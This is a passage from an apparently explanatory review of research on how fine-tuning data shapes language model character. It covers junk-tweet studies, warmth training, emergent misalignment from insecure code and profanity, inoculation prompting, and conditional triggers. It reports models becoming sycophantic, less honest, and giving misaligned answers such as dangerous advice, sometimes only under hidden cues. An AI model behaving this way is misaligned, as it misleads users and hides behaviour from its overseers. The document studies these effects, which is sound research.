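The model trained on pure junk scored 73.5 points higher on psychopathy than the original model. But the control model, trained only on long tweets that nobody had liked, also scored 37.5 points higher than the original. Comparing the junk model only with the original would therefore make the effect of junk look about twice as large as it does against the control.

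The control tweets lowered the narcissism score by 11.6 points, so the junk model scored 25.1 points above the control model but only 13.5 above the original. The risk score on harmful requests rose by 27.4 points, of which the control tweets accounted for 6.6.

Xing and colleagues describe a dose response, meaning that more junk does more damage. Psychopathy does not fit this well, since it fell by about 10 points as the share of junk rose from 20 to 50 per cent and then jumped by almost 45. The risk score jumped between 20 and 50 per cent junk and then stayed level. Agreeableness fits best, since training on the control tweets left it unchanged and it fell with every increase in junk.

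The figures for the mixtures are also unstable. An earlier version of the paper has the same scores for the original model and for pure junk, but it puts psychopathy at 33.5 for the control tweets and 57.2 for the half-junk mixture, compared with 39.7 and 29.4 in the revised version. The half-junk score moved by 28 points, not far short of the 36-point gap between junk and control. The researchers may have chosen different control tweets or trained the models again.

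The evidence that junk is harmful is even weaker under the quality definition. Llama's risk score on harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 84.4 after training on junk, but it rose almost as much, to 83.8, after training on tweets that GPT-4o mini had labelled high quality. Narcissism was slightly lower after junk than after the high-quality tweets. Psychopathy was higher after junk (46.1) than after high-quality tweets (25.8), but it was only 9.3 after the mixture with 80 per cent junk.

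### Mostly one model

None of the Qwen models showed anything like Llama's rise in psychopathy. These are the scores under the popularity definition.

| Model | No tweets | Control tweets | Junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

All four models had a higher psychopathy score after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets, though in two of them the difference was about a point. For Qwen3 4B, comparing the junk-trained model with the original instead would suggest that junk tweets had removed almost all signs of psychopathy.

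Xing and colleagues combined the four models with a measure of effect size called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average after junk − average after control) / s.

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores across models, pooled over the two conditions, and J corrects for small samples. With four models in each condition, J is 0.87. The researchers treat a g above 0.3 as a non-trivial effect. For psychopathy, the average difference is 11.5 points and s is 28.6, which gives a g of about 0.35. Without Llama, the average difference would be only 3.3 points.

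The evidence from other traits is more consistent. Agreeableness was lower after training on junk tweets than on control tweets in every model, by 11.0 points in Llama and by 2 to 3 points in each Qwen model. Narcissism was higher after junk tweets by 10.1 points in the smallest Qwen model and 7.9 in Qwen3 4B. These modest changes are in the direction one would expect if popular tweets made a model sound more self-centred and less considerate.

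It is not clear why Llama reacted so strongly. If the retraining had left it unable to follow the test and it had chosen answers at random, all its scores would have moved towards the middle. But its conscientiousness score stayed between 89 and 90 before the retraining, after training on control tweets and after training on junk tweets. Something more specific must have changed in how it answered the psychopathy questions.

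The model may have inferred a callous speaker from the tweets. Popular tweets that mock people could plausibly suggest callousness, but it is harder to see why long, ignored ones would too. The researchers did not select either set for abuse, whereas Li and colleagues arguably did when they used 4chan posts in their study. The researchers also did not train the model on deliberately harmful answers, which can change a model's character broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment.

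### Ordinary tweets and ordinary web pages

The control group cannot show why Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7. Training on tweets of any kind may raise it, or continued pretraining on any text may. Retraining can do damage by itself. Xing and colleagues also tried raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, to ten times its usual value. At that rate, the control tweets alone cut Llama's score for finding information in long passages from 93.9 to 40.3. Xiangyu Qi and others had already found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

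A better test needs a model given the same amount of further training on text from outside Twitter. The revised paper includes one, trained on web pages from C4, and another trained on randomly drawn tweets. Both were trained on the same number of tokens as the junk model and received the same instruction tuning. Higher scores are better in the first two rows of the table and worse in the last two.

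| Test (Llama 3 8B) | No further text | C4 pages | Control tweets | Random tweets | Junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with reasoning | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long passages | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Risk, AdvBench requests | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |
| Risk, HH-RLHF prompts | 57.2 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 67.8 | 70.8 |

HH-RLHF is a second set of prompts, written by people who were trying to draw harmful replies from a model.

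The model retrained on ordinary web pages (C4) lost about half as much in reasoning as the junk model, and its risk on AdvBench rose about half as much. About half of the junk model's change on these measures therefore probably comes from the retraining itself rather than the tweets. Retraining had little effect on long passages, where the C4 model lost 3.6 points and the junk model lost 22.9.

Random tweets did nearly as much harm as junk on everything except reasoning, where they did no more harm than C4. Half of the tweets in the collection were shorter than 30 tokens, but very few were popular, so brevity may account for most of what the random and junk sets have in common. The original control tweets were much longer than usual, which probably made junk look worse by comparison. On AdvBench, junk was 20.8 points worse than the control tweets but only 5.7 points worse than random tweets.

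*AI models can get brain rot, too* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026), published by one of the universities involved in the research, attributes the decline to "frivolous online content". The results for random tweets suggest that much of the same decline can occur even when the tweets aren't chosen for being frivolous.

Xing and colleagues ran these two extra controls for reasoning, long passages and safety, but not for personality. They could fill the gap without new training by giving TRAIT to the C4 and random-tweet models. If the C4 model also scored about 40 for psychopathy, the retraining would be the likely cause of the control group's rise. If its score stayed near 2 while the random-tweet model's rose, the cause would be something about tweets. Training another model on short tweets with no likes would show how much popularity adds to the effect of length. The researchers would also need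 to train each model several times, because the half-junk result changed so much between versions of the paper.

No one seems to have independently replicated the personality results yet. The nearest comparison is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which measured the same three dark traits in models whose pretraining text differed in what it said about AI systems. Later assistant training removed most of the differences in these traits. Psychopathy scores remained higher in models trained on unfiltered text, with or without added artificial text about misaligned AI, but that result was inconclusive.

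The order of training differs between the two studies, which may matter. Xing and colleagues trained finished assistants on tweets, then applied only light instruction tuning. A model trained on the same tweets during pretraining, before full assistant training, might keep much less of their influence.

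## Fine-tuning the same answers into a warmer tone

Junk and control tweets differ in length, wording and subject, so training on them can't isolate the effect of tone. A cleaner method is to train a model on the same answers rewritten in a different tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) did this with five assistants. Training on warmer versions of ordinary answers raised the models' error rates by 7.43 percentage points on average and made them more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed more often with users who were wrong. A revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with the same main result and some extra controls.

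### Making the answers warmer

The answers came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual, technical and creative ones, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with instructions to preserve every fact and add little length. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers.

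They measured warmth with SocioT, a score introduced in *HumT DumT* (2025). GPT-2 estimates how likely a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said":

warmth = log p(text | warm openings) − log p(text | cold openings).

The warm openings mention a friend, lover, mentor or idol, and the cold ones mention a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. All five models' scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

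SocioT is a crude measure. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with people's ratings of how empathetic different answers to the same question were. SocioT matched those ratings on which of two answers was more empathetic only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. But empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and human ratings that Ibrahim and colleagues collected for the *Nature* version confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

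### More errors, especially with sad users

The models answered 500 questions from each of three tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as queries about a relative). They also answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of them, it agreed with one researcher 90 per cent of the time and with another 86 per cent.

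Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. When asked which war had the most casualties without American involvement, the warm version of GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States "played a significant role in it".

The figure of 7.43 comes from a logistic regression that allows for differences between tests and models:

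log odds of a wrong answer = 0.427 × warm + test + model + constant,

where "warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one. Warmth training therefore multiplied the odds of an error by e^0.427, or about 1.53. A model that was wrong 20 per cent of the time would be wrong about 28 per cent of the time after it.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the remark expressed sadness, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and shrank to 5.2 points when it expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief. The table shows how many points each model's error rate rose, averaged over the four tests.

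| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness widened the gap in three models but narrowed it in Mistral Small and GPT-4o, so the average of 11.9 does not describe a general rule. The regression treats thousands of answers as separate observations, but they come from only five models, each trained once.

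Sycophancy doesn't explain the whole 11-point gap, because warm models also made more mistakes when the user expressed no belief. The gap in those cases was 7.6 points across all the kinds of message, so the false belief added 3.4 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also say that warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm false beliefs. This figure seems to compare total error rates when the user was wrong, which were roughly 24 per cent for the original models and 35 per cent for the warm ones, so it includes mistakes the warm models would have made anyway.

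### Where the 10 to 30 points come from

According to the abstracts of both versions, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which seems inconsistent with an average of 7.43. The preprint's detailed results explain most of the difference, because they show that the abstracts' range describes the worse cases. The results cover 18 kinds of message for each model, and the increases run from 0.25 points for Llama 8B on plain questions to 27.5 for Qwen when a sad user stated a false belief. Only about a third of the increases reach 10 points. Nearly all of those come from Mistral Small and Qwen, and none come from GPT-4o.

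In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the range as "up to 30% less accurate", which does not distinguish percentage points from relative change. In Qwen's worst case, accuracy fell from 76.8 to 49.3 per cent, a loss of 27.5 percentage points but a relative fall of 36 per cent.

The *Nature* version also corrects the comparison for sadness. The preprint compared the 11.9-point gap with 6.8 points for plain questions and described it as nearly double. The 6.8 appears to be a simple average over the tests and models, whereas the 11.9 comes from a regression. The *Nature* version uses the regression's figure for plain questions, 7.43, which makes the increase 60 per cent.

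### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the new text, as the tweet experiments showed. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore checked general ability with MMLU and with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most scores changed by less than three points. The exception was Llama 8B's MMLU score, which fell from 63.8 to 55.2 per cent. Yet the model's errors on plain questions hardly rose, so lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the main result. These tests are less informative about how a model talks, because an MMLU answer is a single letter.

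Unlike training on tweets, warmth training did not make models more willing to help with dangerous requests. On AdvBench, no model's refusal rate changed by more than two points.

Answer length explained little of the effect of warmth either. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter answers were slightly more often wrong. The marking scheme favoured long answers because it accepted any answer that contained a match for the correct one. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

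The most informative check was training towards a cold style. GPT-4o removed reassurance, encouragement and words like "we" from the warm answers, and the researchers trained Qwen and Llama 70B on the result. Because the cold answers were made from the warm ones, any fact that GPT-4o lost in the first rewriting would be missing from both sets. In a separate check, the researchers did not change the original models' weights and instead asked for warmth in a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

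| Treatment | Llama 70B: plain | Llama 70B: false belief | Qwen 32B: plain | Qwen 32B: false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm training | −4.8 | −4.5 | −9.7 | −13.2 |
| Cold training | +7.1 | +5.9 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Warm system prompt | +4.4 | +0.5 | −4.1 | −9.3 |

Cold training left Qwen almost unchanged and improved Llama. The *Nature* version adds a cold-trained GPT-4o, which also stayed close to the original model. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself cause the errors, at least in large models.

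The comparison is not perfectly balanced, though. Assistants already write in a fairly impersonal register, so making them cold probably requires a smaller change than making them warm. Ibrahim and colleagues also had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one to keep it stable, which would also limit the change.

The paper describes the system prompt's effect as similar to that of training, though weaker and less consistent. This is true of Qwen, but the warm prompt made Llama 70B more accurate on plain questions. A warm tone therefore does not always reduce accuracy, even in a model that became less accurate when trained to be warm.

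### Training on the original answers

The study included no model trained on the original ShareGPT answers. Shi and colleagues supplied this control, using a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. They trained three models, each with 8 billion parameters, on three versions of the set. One version kept the original answers, another made them all warm, and the third matched the tone to the request, so that a question about code got a direct answer and a personal problem got a warm one. The table gives the average change in score, in points, on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.

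| Answers used for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 |
| All warm | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.3 |
| Tone matched to request | −3.7 | −5.7 | −8.0 |

Fine-tuning on the original answers did about as much damage as fine-tuning on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than warmth. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports a similar result. Fine-tuning on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lowered TruthfulQA scores about as much as fine-tuning on the same amount of Reddit text did.

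This result weakens the case against warmth in small models but doesn't overturn the original study. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold answers were all much larger and may have been harder to damage. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate.

The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, where tone has little chance to affect the answer, while Ibrahim and colleagues let the models reply freely. Shi and colleagues tested sycophancy by asking the model for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user had given theirs. This test could hardly have detected an increase, because Llama already sided with the user 96 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning.

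### Friendly grammar or kind words

Even if warm training causes errors, register may not be the reason. The instructions to GPT-4o specified contractions, an inclusive "we" and a relaxed, conversational style, all of which move a text towards the involved end of Biber's first dimension. But they also specified empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, which a writer can offer in any register, including that of a formal letter of condolence.

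The difference matters because validation is closer to agreement. A model that learns to open with "It makes sense that you feel that way" may well accept whatever the user says next. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language often accompanies a reluctance to contradict people, so training a model on warm language could also make it less likely to contradict users. The link could be persona inference or a simple association between phrases.

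Shi and colleagues tested system prompts, and their results may help show which part of a warm tone does the harm. One prompt asked for extreme empathy and made emotional connection the highest priority, but did not ask for informality. Another was the friendly prompt from Ibrahim's study, with its contractions and "we". GPT-4o rated the empathy of the models' replies to counselling questions from 1 to 5. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

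| Model and prompt | Empathy | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain | 3.7 | 82.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, extreme empathy | 4.7 | 81.1 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, friendly | 4.3 | 80.9 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 3.5 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extreme empathy | 4.7 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, friendly | 4.7 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 42.6 |

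In both models, the friendly prompt produced no more empathy than the extreme one, but it led to lower scores on all three tests. The extra loss could come from the informal register or from the instruction to act like a close friend. The friendly prompt is also much longer, which might distract a small model. GPT-4o mini's large loss on TriviaQA may be partly due to the scoring, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty reply is more likely to paraphrase the expected answer.

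The framing of a request can also matter a great deal. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model agreed with users' errors 93 per cent of the time when the prompt was casual, 5 per cent when it was neutral and 2 per cent when it addressed the model as an expert. Such a large difference suggests that the casual prompt did more than set a tone. It may have implied that the user wanted agreement.

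To isolate register, a researcher would need four versions of each training answer, with and without informal grammar and with and without validation. These invented answers show the four combinations for a user who is annoyed that their bread went stale in the fridge.

| | No validation | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Refrigeration accelerates staling. Freezing prevents it. | Such waste is understandably frustrating. Refrigeration accelerates staling. Freezing prevents it. |
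| Informal | It's the fridge! Bread goes stale faster in there, so let's freeze it. | Ugh, that's so annoying! It's the fridge. Bread goes stale faster in there, so let's freeze it. |

The researcher would train several copies of a model on each version and some on the original answers, then use Biber's features to check the models' grammar. To measure the effect of register, the researcher would compare errors after informal and formal training, averaging over the versions with and without validation. Comparing all four groups would also show whether informality did harm only when combined with validation. Presenting the models with false beliefs would test whether register alone makes a model sycophantic.

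*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) already uses part of this method. It takes conversations containing risky advice and rewrites only the assistant's replies, in German, in Shakespearean English, in rhyme and in capital letters. Because the advice stayed the same, the researchers could measure the spread of the style separately from the spread of the bad behaviour.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

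Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but leave open whether either method would work.

Shi and colleagues came closer to a solution by choosing training requests that resembled the tests. They had GPT-4o answer each of 4,803 requests about subjects such as mathematics, medicine and mental health twice, once in a warm tone and once in a tone suited to the subject. After training on the warm answers, the three models' average scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA fell by no more than a point. On six measures of empathy, these models scored higher than both the original models and those trained on the varied tones in 17 of 18 comparisons.

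Uniform warmth still lowered scores on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The table gives the percentage of honest responses.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 31 | 68 |
| All warm | 27 | 22 | 55 |
| Tone suited to subject | 42 | 51 | 62 |

The warm models were the least honest in every case. This supports the original study, whose conspiracy questions come from the same benchmark. But the test had only 125 questions, and no model was trained on neutral answers to the same requests. The better result for varied tones also can't be attributed to tone alone, because the firm answers in that set may have corrected users more often.

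The warm models also coped with emotional users better than Ibrahim's results suggest. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes offered crisis support instead of an answer. The warm Llama's accuracy fell only from 53 to 49 per cent.

Rewarding empathy directly was less successful. In a single trial with Qwen2.5 7B, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They scored answers mainly on empathy, giving less weight to length and general quality. The model's empathy rating rose from 3.6 to 3.9, but its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about six points.

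In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found correlated directions for warmth and sycophancy in the activations of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They then steered the model along each direction and measured how often it chose the warm or the sycophantic option in multiple-choice questions.

| Steering | Sycophantic choices | Warm choices |
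|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, after separating the directions | 51.5% | 42–43% |

Adding warmth did not make the model more sycophantic, but its sycophancy rate was already 85 per cent, which left little room for an increase. Suppressing sycophancy, at least in this model, cut the number of warm choices by more than half. Separating the two directions mathematically restored some of the warmth but left it well below the starting level.

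Other parts of a friendly manner, such as praise, seem easier to separate from accepting users' mistakes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering Qwen3 30B towards or away from praise had no measurable effect on how often it agreed with users.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which had new training data on personal guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when users asked about relationships, and that it improved in other areas too. But a lower rate of sycophancy does not show that a model has stayed warm, so a test has to measure both sycophancy and warmth.

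Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, test models on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user puts pressure on the model over several messages. They score separately whether the model keeps to the evidence and whether it responds appropriately to the user's feelings. For example, a user who believes the earth is flat might say that friends have humiliated them for it. A good reply is sympathetic about the humiliation but says clearly that the earth is round.

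None of the eight current models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested managed this balance reliably. Telling the models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but also more dismissive of the user's feelings. To make the scenarios hard, the researchers wrote two for each situation and preferred the one that another model had failed, so failures are probably less common in ordinary use.

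## Narrow fine-tuning that changes the whole character

A warm tone suits almost any conversation, so we would expect training for warmth to have wide effects. Other researchers have trained a model on one narrow habit and found changes in conversations unrelated to it. A model trained to write insecure code may give dangerous medical advice, and one trained on some old names for birds may describe the United States as it was in the 1880s.

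Such changes would be surprising if the model had only copied a manner of writing, but not if it had inferred a speaker.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for help with Python code, where every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The trained model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Such answers were a minority, but they were more common than before the training. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with human values or the developer's intentions.

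The original tests found no misalignment when the users in the training examples requested insecure code for educational purposes, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it. The effect also occurs without code. OpenAI found that training a model on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects could cause misalignment, while training on correct answers did not.

### Old birds and bad language

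Insecure code and wrong answers can do harm, so a model trained on them might have learned to be harmful. Betley and colleagues later trained a model to use outdated names for birds, which harms nobody. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the trained model said the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Talkie needed 260 billion tokens of old text to acquire its Victorian manner, but a modern model has already been trained on text about the period, so a set of bird names can be enough to make it answer as if it were living then. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that side effects of this kind sometimes fail to appear when researchers repeat the training.

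A 2025 forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, describes a closer test of register. Its author had one model explain randomly chosen Wikipedia topics and another add frequent swearing to the answers while keeping them accurate and helpful. Two models checked the rewritten answers and rejected any that insulted the reader, added speculation or demeaned a group of people, which left about 2,000. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these and another on the polite originals, then asked both copies the open-ended questions from the insecure-code study.

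The answers were hard to score. The first judge, a language model, marked down harmless answers because they contained swearing. A second judge, told to ignore tone, still did so to some extent. It gave 0 out of 100 to a reply that crudely asked a bored user what was boring them and offered to help. The author therefore read the 75 answers with the worst scores and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were merely selfish. The comparison model gave no malicious answers.

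In the author's view, all 75 answers could have come from the type of person who swears a lot. The harmful ones sounded more like an unpleasant person than like the cartoon villain of the insecure-code experiment. When offered a wish, the model once asked for help finding a woman called Betty who had left. This gave it an invented past, much as the film subtitles had given Julia one. Its plans for ruling the world included a global minimum wage and a near-total ban on fossil fuels.

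The profane model also insulted users, although the checks were meant to keep insults to the reader out of its training answers. This suggests that it had learned more than a vocabulary, but not necessarily that it had inferred what kind of person would talk this way. In ordinary text, insults often follow swear words, so a model that swears early in a reply makes an insult more probable a few words later. The author proposed testing this by having the original model, before fine-tuning, continue from the profane model's first swear word. If the continuations were just as hostile, the swearing alone would explain the hostility.

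The experiment was small, with one model and one main rater, and the 75 worst answers cannot show how common malice was overall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives some support to the experiment's finding that profanity and insecure code produce different characters. It reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed.

### Which speaker would write this?

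Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic explain such results with the persona selection model. They propose that a model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, training a model on a reply to a request makes it more like the characters who would have given that reply.

They draw on the idea that fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two possible speakers, A and B, the rule is

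new odds of A = old odds of A × p(reply | request, A) / p(reply | request, B).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model is writing either as a courteous adviser or as a sarcastic forum user, and that the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the adviser. A user asks why their bread has gone stale, and the training reply is "It's the fridge, genius." The adviser would write this once in 10,000 replies and the forum user once in 500, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Suppose too that the forum user guesses at 40 per cent of questions they can't answer, and the adviser at 5 per cent. The table shows what happens after one such reply, and after a second with the same ratio.

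| Sarcastic replies in training | Odds, forum user to adviser | Probability of forum user | Expected rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | 5% |
| One | 20 to 99 | 17% | 11% |
| Two | 400 to 99 | 80% | 33% |

The training replies contain no guesses, and the information in them about the fridge is correct. Guessing becomes more common after training only because the forum user is now the more likely speaker.

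The result depends on the likelihood ratio. If both speakers use contractions equally often in casual conversation, then "it's" has a ratio of 1 and gives no information about which speaker is writing. Gracheva found that grammar of this kind depends much more on the situation than on the writer, so many features of a register may have ratios close to 1. An insult or an archaic bird name is far more distinctive. Weak clues can still add up, since a ratio of 1.05 repeated in 100 independent examples multiplies the odds by about 130. Without measuring these ratios, it is hard to predict which registers should change a model's character.

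Marks and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for the broader idea behind a Bayesian account of fine-tuning, though they consider the strict version somewhat too strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, even though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Assistants also sometimes write as if they were human. When explaining why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

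Researchers at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that strongly controlled emergent misalignment, and they could strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour by adjusting that feature. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The fine-tuning apparently made use of a representation of such characters that the model had already learned.

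The theory is so flexible that it might also have explained the opposite results. If training on insecure code had caused no wider change, a supporter could have said that most people who write such code are careless rather than malicious. The formula partly answers this objection. The number of careless programmers affects the odds before training, and training then changes those odds through the likelihood ratio. As long as malicious programmers write such code more often than honest experts do, training should make a malicious author more likely relative to an honest expert. But it should also make a careless author more likely, and to predict which increase would be larger, a researcher would need to know how often each kind of programmer writes code like the training examples. The bird names support the theory better, because few modern speakers seem likely to use them.

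### When the user asks for it

The likelihood ratio also depends on the request. If the user in the bread example had asked for a sarcastic answer, the courteous adviser might be as likely as the forum user to write "It's the fridge, genius." The ratio would then be about 1, and training on the reply would favour neither speaker.

Inoculation prompting applies this idea. Researchers add text to the training examples instructing the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that text out when they use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

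Two teams published the method in 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training requests asked for brevity, the trained model kept almost all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". These models showed no emergent misalignment when they were given no system prompt, or one that asked for a helpful and honest assistant.

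They had still learned the behaviour. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, as did "You write secure code", even though that prompt should suggest an honest programmer.

Dubiński and colleagues studied such triggers more broadly. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time.

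The format of a request can work as a trigger too. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without an instruction to answer in the form of a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, ordinary format | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, ordinary format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
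|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the effect of such cues either. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure-code data, which had seemed harmless in 2025, gave misaligned answers when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

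Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in particular settings. On this view, a model's text still reflects a speaker with a character, but that character may not persist across settings. A model could therefore pass every test in the ordinary chat register and behave quite differently in another.

### Closeness to the training text

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve a speaker, is that a fine-tuned model may behave as it did in training whenever a new prompt resembles the training prompts, and misbehave less as the resemblance fades. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They are not the team that trained models on 4chan.

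They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for each prompt and for the prompts in the training set. Their measure of distance was

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the prompt's activations and the training prompts' average.

They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts evil answers, because it comes from the model's best-performing layer and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which would be easier to predict than individual answers.

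Similarity also helps explain the odd triggers for inoculated models. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when its activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. "You write secure code" closely resembles "You write insecure code" in wording and subject, even though it describes the opposite behaviour.

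The result most relevant to register comes from Li and colleagues, who took bad medical advice written as questions and answers and rewrote it as Python functions that returned the same advice. They did the same with answers expressing unpopular tastes (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos), which can also cause emergent misalignment, and they turned insecure code into advice. The change of format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average, and advice caused more misalignment than code. The content was the same, so the form of the text evidently affects how far its influence spreads.

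The form also affected the models' activations. For each trained model, the researchers found the direction in its activations that separated misaligned answers from good ones. They then compared these directions between training sets using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
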